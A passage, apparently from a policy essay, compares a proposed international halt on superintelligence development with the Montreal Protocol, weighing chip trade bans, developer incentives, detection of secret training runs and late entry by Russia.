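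A narrower ban on AI chips would have less effect than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, since the three states would mainly lose their Chinese supplies. Under the Protocol, CFC producers could also switch to selling substitutes, which gave them a reason to support it. AI developers could keep selling existing AI under a halt, but nothing would replace the profits they expected from superintelligence.

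CFC violations are also easier to detect than secret training runs, which leave no trace in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists measuring the air reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and others later traced much of it to eastern China.

China and India could also join the ozone treaty a few years late without ruining the result, because the damage depended on the total amount of chemicals released over many years. A halt could work with Russia joining that late only if Russia could not build a superintelligence in the meantime. Russia's small stock of chips probably gives the founders a few years to negotiate, provided China does not sell Russia many more.
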